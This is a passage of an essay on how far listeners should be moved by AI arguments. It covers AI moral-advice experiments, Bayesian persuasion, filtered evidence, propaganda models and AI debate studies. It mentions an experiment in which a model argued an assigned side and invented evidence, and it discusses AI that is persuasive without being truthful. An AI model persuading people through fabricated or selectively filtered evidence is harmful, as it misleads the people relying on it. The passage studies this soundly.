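The statistical result is weaker than it sounds. The published averages imply that people moved by about 9.9 points when the recommendation came with good reasons, 3 points more than when it came with none. A rough calculation from the test statistics gives a 95% confidence interval for this difference of about −1 to 7 points. So the data are consistent with good reasons adding nothing to the effect of the recommendation alone, or with doubling it.

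The "good" reasons may also not have been very good. In the first study, people rated the quality of the self-interested advice at only 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. The advice about the laptop also included the claim that the uncle would "likely understand", which readers might well doubt. An argument that a careful reader finds mediocre shouldn't move her much further than no argument would.

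The third problem is that the version without reasons still contained one. It restated the dilemma, including that the uncle had offered $200 and that the laptop could sell for $300. The extra $100 is an obvious reason to prefer the second buyer. A recommendation to take the higher price could prompt someone to think about that reason again and give it more weight. They would then be responding to a reason, although the assistant hadn't argued for it.

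This explanation fits the second study well. If people were mainly reconsidering what they already knew, it would make little difference whether the system that prompted them had earlier recommended potted plants. But the explanation doesn't easily account for how people responded to the version that gave absurd reasons. That version also recommended the sale and mentioned both prices, so it should have prompted the same thoughts, yet people moved away from the recommendation.

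If people defer to a source until they notice a red flag, that explains why absurd advice failed to persuade them, but not why they moved in the opposite direction. A bad argument for selling the laptop online isn't a reason to sell it to the uncle. Perhaps people assumed they would have seen a better argument if there were one, or perhaps they were reacting against advice they found silly. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

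A control group that read the neutral summary without a recommendation would help settle whether people were deferring to the AI. If the summary alone moved people as far as the summary plus recommendation, they weren't deferring. The third study had no such group, so it can't show how much people would have shifted just from looking at the dilemma again. Researchers could also ask people to list their considerations before and after the advice. Someone who had merely deferred would have no new considerations to list and no reason to weigh the old ones differently.

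Participants' own reports are of limited help. Those who saw good reasons were more likely to say that the advice made them rethink their answer, but they didn't change it significantly more than those who saw no reasons. Participants generally said that the AI had not affected their answers, and denied that its recommendation was itself a reason to change them. Some must have been mistaken, because the type of advice clearly affected the answers.

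### When deference responds to reasons

Deferring to a source can itself be a way of responding to reasons, although we have treated the two as opposites so far. The fact that a reliable source believes something is evidence for it. In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that people depend on others for most of what they know, and that this is usually rational. He counts facts about who believes something, and how many people do, as evidence. On his view, people with false beliefs have often responded reasonably to misleading evidence of this sort, so the fault lies largely in their surroundings.

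We can put a number on how much a source's word is worth. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an adviser is right with probability *r*, whichever answer is correct. Its endorsement then favours the answer it gives by a likelihood ratio of

r / (1 − r)

When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is right 90% of the time provides 9-to-1 evidence for the answer it gives, even if it gives no reasons. An adviser that is right half the time provides no evidence, and one that is right 20% of the time provides 4-to-1 evidence for the other answer.

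A person who defers for this reason may not change her mind much further when she hears the adviser's arguments. If she already trusts that the adviser has considered the relevant trials, learning what they found mostly tells her how it reached a conclusion she has already accepted. Deference can therefore be entirely reasonable even if advice is found to work equally well with and without reasons.

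Whether deference is responsive to reasons depends on when the person would defer and when she wouldn't. She must defer more when she has good evidence that a source is reliable, and less when that evidence is weaker. The evidence must also concern the right subject, since a system that writes excellent computer code may be unreliable about herbal supplements. And she must be able to notice when a particular answer is wrong, even if she generally trusts the source. Fischer and Ravizza require these same abilities for receptivity, but here she applies them to sources instead of arguments.

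Participants in the third study by Landes and colleagues noticed when something was wrong with an answer, at least when it involved sentient laptops. Such errors are easy to notice, but people who would follow any advice at all would have missed them. In the second study, however, people had just rated the adviser's record as bad but didn't treat it as evidence against the adviser. Students who got no feedback did much the same in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

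In defence of the participants, the final advice in the second study was much better than the earlier advice, and people seem to have revised their opinion of the system when they saw it. The average rating of the absurd system rose from −33 to about 1. If a colleague who usually talks nonsense makes a sensible suggestion, it would be foolish to reject it because of who made it. But this defence works only if people could tell that the advice was sensible, in which case they were weighing it and not just deferring to it.

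Researchers could test for responsive deference by giving people recommendations without reasons from advisers with different track records. The recommendations should concern questions where participants can't think of any reasons themselves, such as questions about invented supplements. People who track reliability should follow an adviser that has been right nine times out of ten more often than one that has been right five times out of ten.

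The woman with the supplement would pass a version of this test if she had checked several of the assistant's earlier claims about medicines and found them accurate. Her deference would then rest on good evidence, even if she never understood the point about bad weeks. But she would be less able to judge a friend's praise for his back cream, because she wouldn't know why the assistant was right about her supplement.

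### Facts and moral questions

The experiments on conspiracy theories and those on moral dilemmas appear to conflict. Removing the evidence eliminated the effect on conspiracy beliefs, but removing the reasons made no significant difference to moral judgements. This is probably partly because the reasons served different purposes in the two cases.

Someone who believes that the moon landings were faked may never have heard why the flag appeared to wave. The model's explanation gives her information she couldn't easily have worked out, so removing it removes most of what could have changed her mind. But the person deciding about the laptop already knows everything that matters, and the advice can only draw attention to some of it. Even an excellent moral reasoner might therefore respond about equally to advice with and without reasons.

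The participants also started from different positions. The conspiracy experiments recruited people who already believed a theory and could cite evidence for it. The moral dilemmas were hypothetical and chosen because people find them difficult, and no participant's worldview depended on the answers. People may be more willing to adopt a stranger's recommendation when they have no settled opinion to give up. Testing evenly balanced factual questions and deeply held moral beliefs would show whether the subject matters when initial beliefs are similarly strong.

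Many philosophers consider deference more troubling on moral questions than on other questions. It seems fine to believe in a new phase of matter because a physicist says it exists, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because your best friend or your ethics professor says so. Landes and colleagues cite philosophers who argue, for example, that moral deference may prevent people from developing their own understanding or may leave them acting on values that aren't authentically theirs.

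These objections to deferring apply even when the adviser is right. Someone who gives her uncle the laptop because an AI told her to has done the right thing, but by Wolf's standard she hasn't done it for the right reasons. She may not see why it was right, and she might break her next promise if nobody is there to advise her.

A moral adviser's reliability is also harder to establish. We can check an assistant's claims about medicines against trials, and its predictions against what happens, but there are no uncontroversial answers against which to check its advice on dilemmas about family and money. A person could compare its advice with her own judgement in cases where she feels sure, and trust it more if they usually agree. This gives her some evidence, but it also favours advisers that share her blind spots. Responsive deference is therefore possible in principle on moral questions,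 but a few minutes with AdviceAI would not provide enough evidence to justify it.

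## Whether a careful listener should be moved at all

How much to trust a source depends on how often it is right, and something similar may hold for its arguments. Suppose the woman learns that her assistant could have made an equally convincing case *for* the supplement if the manufacturer had deployed it. Then the case she heard is evidence of which side the assistant was on, but very weak evidence about whether the supplement works. If so, she might have done better to listen without changing her mind.

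### The selection argument

What a compelling argument is worth as evidence depends on this ratio:

P(compelling case | the claim is true) / P(compelling case | the claim is false)

This likelihood ratio measures what an argument shows about the supplement, whereas the earlier ones measured what a change of mind shows about the listener. "Compelling" here means only that the listener finds the argument convincing when she hears it.

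Suppose the woman starts out 80% sure that the supplement works, leaving a 20% chance that it doesn't. The table shows, with invented numbers, how confident she should be that it doesn't work after hearing a compelling case for that conclusion.

| Who makes the case | Chance of a compelling case if the supplement doesn't work | Chance if it does work | Ratio | Her confidence that it doesn't work |
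|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with little skill | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 to 1 | 60% |
| A skilled human | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| A far more skilled AI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 to 1 | 20% |

A more skilled persuader also argues better for true claims, but has less room to improve there. As both probabilities approach 1, so does the ratio. A woman who knows she is talking to the AI in the last row should hardly change her mind. If she gives up the supplement anyway, she is treating nearly worthless evidence as strong, when being responsive to reasons would have meant holding firm.

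Today's models may be closer to the last row than people are, though they aren't in it. The success rates in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues imply that when a human adviser persuaded a confident adult on the last question, the persuasion was about 2 to 1 evidence that the adviser was right. When GPT-5 persuaded one, it was only about 1.2 to 1 evidence. This difference could be due to chance.

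The argument doesn't depend on lying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, discusses a "clever arguer" who may say only true things but can leave out whatever he likes. His example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Here is the answer for three ways of choosing:

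- The speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results. The probability is 89%.
- The speaker reports every head. The other seven flips were then tails, and the probability is 6%.
- The speaker wants you to think the coin favours heads, and always names three heads if there are three to name. The probability is 59%.

The third speaker could find three heads among a thousand flips whichever way the coin was biased, so the report would be no evidence of the bias. A model trained on much of what people have written about sleep can likewise choose from a great deal of evidence.

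By the same reasoning, a weak case from a strong persuader is evidence against its conclusion. If the AI in the table failed to produce a compelling argument, the woman's confidence that the supplement doesn't work should fall from 20% to about 8%, since failure is three times as likely if the supplement works. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* uses a statistical model to make this point about the "backfire effect", in which people who hear arguments against a belief end up holding it more strongly. This can be a rational response from someone who expected better arguments.

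### Losing trust in arguments generally

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, extends the worry beyond any one conversation. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and says it is plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. If both claims are true, it argues, we lose some of our warrant for any belief we form by following an argument, because highly persuasive arguments will be everywhere and a poor guide to the truth.

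This is undercutting defeat on a large scale. The woman who learns what her assistant can do should go back to roughly what she thought before, even if that was wrong, although she hasn't learned that the supplement works.

If AI could make any claim convincing, a listener would have reason to doubt her sense of conviction even when talking to other people, because they may repeat arguments that an AI wrote. Her sister might pass on a model's point about sleep remedies without either of them knowing where it came from. Experts may have the most to lose. When a good statistician finds an argument about statistics convincing, that is usually a decent sign that the argument is sound, which lets her take up strange new ideas quickly. If AI could convince her of anything, her conviction would be no better a sign than a beginner's.

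The argument that a careful listener should not be moved at all assumes that persuaders succeed about equally often with true and false claims. It may not fully apply now, because current systems still fail to persuade many listeners of either. A sensible listener today has reason to give less weight to what a persuasive model tells her, but not to ignore it.

### Learned helplessness

Some people discounted clever arguments long before chatbots. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends the habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who revised the chronology of ancient history in books such as *Ages in Chaos*, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, then the rebuttals to those, and so on.

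Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Several had theories that seemed just as well supported as Velikovsky's, and the theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood couldn't have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say and ignore good arguments to the contrary. He calls this the correct Bayesian response, because if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced isn't evidence that an argument is true, and he should stick with his prior.

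I think the most useful part of the story is how he found out.

Nobody told him his error rate, but he knew that false theories could convince him, because several incompatible theories had done so and at most one of them could be true.

The woman could run the same test on herself. She could ask the assistant to argue as well as it can that the supplement improves sleep, then that it does nothing, and then that it makes sleep worse. If all three cases convince her, she has learned that the assistant can convince her of false claims, and she should give her conviction little weight on this subject. If only one case holds up, she has some reason to trust it, provided the assistant put equal effort into all three.

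Alexander applies his policy narrowly, mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, though he thinks most people should apply it much more widely. He adds that people who never learn to hold firm against convincing arguments are more likely to fall for homeopathy or terrorism, but only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

### Arguments that keep their force

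The selection argument is weakest where the listener can check the reasoning. Even the cleverest presenter cannot give a valid proof of a false theorem, so a listener who follows every step and finds it valid can trust the result. The sourdough puzzle that Jones and colleagues used is nearly as clear, since anyone can see the answer by counting back one day.

So the woman should calculate the ratio using whether the case survives her check, rather than whether it is compelling. A strong persuader can make a compelling case for almost any falsehood, but it has much less control over whether that case survives a competent check. If the cases for 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones would survive her check, survival is 18 to 1 evidence that a claim is true, even when the case comes from a machine built to persuade.

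Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. A famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both then give equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the difference between the speakers hardly matters any more. His analogy is a pavement that gets slippery when a sprinkler runs, which happens mostly at night. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, knowing that it is night tells you nothing further about the pavement. In symbols,

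P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

If this also holds for persuaders, a woman who fully understands the point about bad weeks needn't care that an AI made it or why it did.

Yudkowsky adds two qualifications. The listener must know enough to follow the argument, or it is just impressive noise. A good authority is also more likely to know of any counterevidence, which the listener can't discover by examining the evidence presented. A persuader might know about a contrary trial that an ordinary expert might miss, and not mention it. The equation therefore holds for proofs, but only partly for arguments from evidence, where it still matters who chose the evidence.

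The persuader's honesty also matters. The table assumed an AI that would argue against the supplement whether or not it worked. An assistant that argues only for what it has good grounds to believe would rarely argue against a supplement that works, so its doing so is evidence that the supplement doesn't work. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* is therefore about systems that are extremely persuasive without being extremely truthful. If the woman could be confident that her assistant was both, she would have good reason to be moved.

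A listener who discounts everything also shuts out true arguments. If the supplement were damaging her liver, she would go on taking it no matter how many studies the assistant showed her. People also tend to discount selectively. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss any evidence one dislikes. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to think a hostile speaker is hiding more of them, so when he mentions awkward facts, she can't dismiss them as filtered. Filtering is mainly a concern for someone who is hearing about a question for the first time and from only one side.

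*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, a 2025 study of debates with language models, found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. That is a good sign only if they were more critical of bad arguments than of good ones. A person who holds firm is still responsive to reasons if she would have changed her mind for a reason she could verify.

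### Misled by real results

A listener who checks every fact can still be misled if somebody else picked the facts. In 1954 a research committee set up by the American tobacco industry sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers. The pamphlet emphasised research that favoured the industry and questioned results that didn't. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to test how well such a strategy can work when nobody falsifies anything.

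In the model, treatment A works half the time and treatment B works slightly more often, but nobody knows this. Each scientist tries whichever treatment seems better, shares the results with other scientists and updates by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no tests. They start out favouring A, and they hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on real results, but only those that make A look better.

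In many of the simulations, the scientists all became more than 99% confident in the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the falsehood. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to fool. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that outright fraud is unnecessary, and often riskier and less effective than selecting which evidence to share.

Suppose, for example, that B is known to help either 60% or 40% of patients, the truth is 60%, and each study has ten patients. In about 17% of studies, B will by chance help fewer than five patients. Out of 100 studies, the propagandist has about 17 to pass on. Each favours the wrong answer by at least 2.25 to 1, so together they favour it by nearly a million to one.

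Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. The policy makers do apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result, but they treat a result from the propagandist like any other, and may even count it twice if a scientist also reports it. By Yudkowsky's standard, they overlook the evidence in how the results reached them. A policy maker who knew that there had been 100 studies, and that the propagandist had passed on every favourable one, would find 17 favourable studies suspiciously few. If B helped only 40% of patients, there should have been about 63, so she could work out the truth from the pamphlet meant to mislead her.

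This suggests that the woman would learn more by asking how many trials there have been, and how the assistant chose these three, than by asking whether the three are real.

### A perfect judge and a clever prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) shows that even a listener who allowed for all of this would not be entirely safe. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, and a judge wants only to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the outcome in full. The judge knows the prosecutor's aim and how he chose to investigate.

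With no investigation, the judge would acquit everybody, since each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation she would convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, it gives these results:

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
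| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

After an incriminating result, the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, or exactly 50%, which leaves the judge indifferent. In the model, she convicts when she is indifferent, but the prosecutor could remove the tie by making the test very slightly more accurate. So the judge convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent.

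She has made no mistake, and her beliefs are exactly what the evidence supports. Yet the investigation has raised the prosecutor's convictions from zero to 60 without making her verdicts more accurate. She gets 70 cases right by convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 of the innocent ones, and she would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence.

A person can therefore be steered while responding perfectly to reasons. The example also shows how a persuader could increase the number of people who cross a midpoint, which several of the experiments counted, by moving many of them just past it.

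The prosecutor can make the judge's belief vary from case to case, but he can't push its average in the direction he wants. Her belief rises to 50% in 60 of 100 cases and falls to zero in the other 40, which averages out at the 30% she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the average must stay the same for any rational listener who shares the persuader's prior and understands how he produces his evidence.

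In the first study by Costello and colleagues, a computer randomly picked which side the model argued, so the side carried no information about whether the theory was true. Participants' average belief still moved toward whichever side the model argued. Ideal listeners who knew the set-up would have expected a good case either way, and their average belief would not have both risen when the model argued for the theory and fallen when it argued against it.

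But these participants had no way of knowing that researchers had assigned the model a side and let it invent evidence, and many may have taken it for an ordinary, fairly honest assistant. The result shows that they misjudged the persuader, which is a different failing from misjudging the arguments. Formal models mostly exclude this failing by assumption. Little (2023), who surveys them, considers only listeners who are fully rational and understand the speaker's strategy.

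The prosecutor's obligation to report what he finds also helps him persuade the judge. Kamenica (2019) explains in a review that this kind of model gives the persuader more power to commit himself than other models of communication do. If the prosecutor could hide a result that clears the defendant or invent one that incriminates him, the judge would believe him less. A chatbot that can say anything should therefore have less influence than the prosecutor over an ideal listener, though it may have more over real listeners, who often don't allow for that freedom.

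### Adding an opponent

Courts deal with one-sided advocates by hearing one from each side. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works in a setting where the decision-maker can verify the information the parties provide.

A sophisticated decision-maker may not need the second advocate. If she knows what facts the speaker could disclose and what he wants, she can assume the worst about anything he leaves out. For example, if the woman knows that every trial has a funder and the manufacturer's chatbot doesn't name one, she can assume it was the manufacturer. The chatbot is then more persuasive if it names the funder whenever it was someone else. A decision-maker who doesn't know what to ask can't do this, and Milgrom and Roberts find that competition alone isn't generally enough to make up for it. Competition helps much more when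 the parties' interests are sharply opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that somebody must want the truth known, whatever it is.

In the supplement example, an opponent would bring up the two trials that the assistant left out. But real questions often have more than two sides, and two advocates may both have reason to omit the same fact. A rival manufacturer's chatbot would attack this herbal remedy, but it wouldn't mention that most people's sleep recovers without any remedy.

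Giving both sides equal time can also mislead. Weatherall and colleagues found that journalists who try to be fair by reporting results on both sides can have much the same effect as a propagandist. If 83 studies point one way and 17 the other, a report that describes one of each hides the most important fact about them, which is that most of them agree.

Experiments on AI debate have tested whether hearing from an opponent helps human judges. In an early one, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about long stories they hadn't read, with help from human experts who had read them. Judges were right 84% of the time when two experts argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when they heard a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

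Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the experts with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Under the selection argument, making a lone persuader more persuasive should have the opposite effect. The result makes sense if extra skill helps the debater defending the true answer more than it helps the other.

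Unlike most listeners, these judges could see which of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine, so part of the benefit may have come from checkable facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, is closer to ordinary persuasion because its judges already had opinions about COVID-19. Debate between two AI advisers made them about 10 percentage points more accurate than a single adviser did. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and about 5 for sceptics.

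Listeners can exercise judgement even when they hear from only one adviser. Someone who always believed an adviser that was wrong half the time would score 50%, so the 74% in the 2023 experiment means that many judges were resisting bad arguments. The debate scores are harder to interpret as evidence about the listener. If the truth is easier to argue for, a person who sides with whoever argues best will usually be right, even if she couldn't have spotted the flaw in a bad argument that nobody answered. Adding an opponent would then reduce her mistakes without making her better at finding flaws herself.

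People who share all their evidence can rationally move further apart if they start with different assumptions about how to weigh it, as Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia (2026) point out in *Change My View*. For example, two listeners who hear both sides of the same debate may differ over how far to trust company-funded trials, and each may be reasoning well.

Someone also has to argue the other side. *Sophistry on steroids?* warns that persuasive AI may let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments" that people use to discuss public questions. The woman can open a second conversation and ask for the best case in favour of her supplement, which takes ten minutes and is probably worth doing. But if both conversations run on the same company's model, anything the company has trained it to leave out will be missing from both sides.
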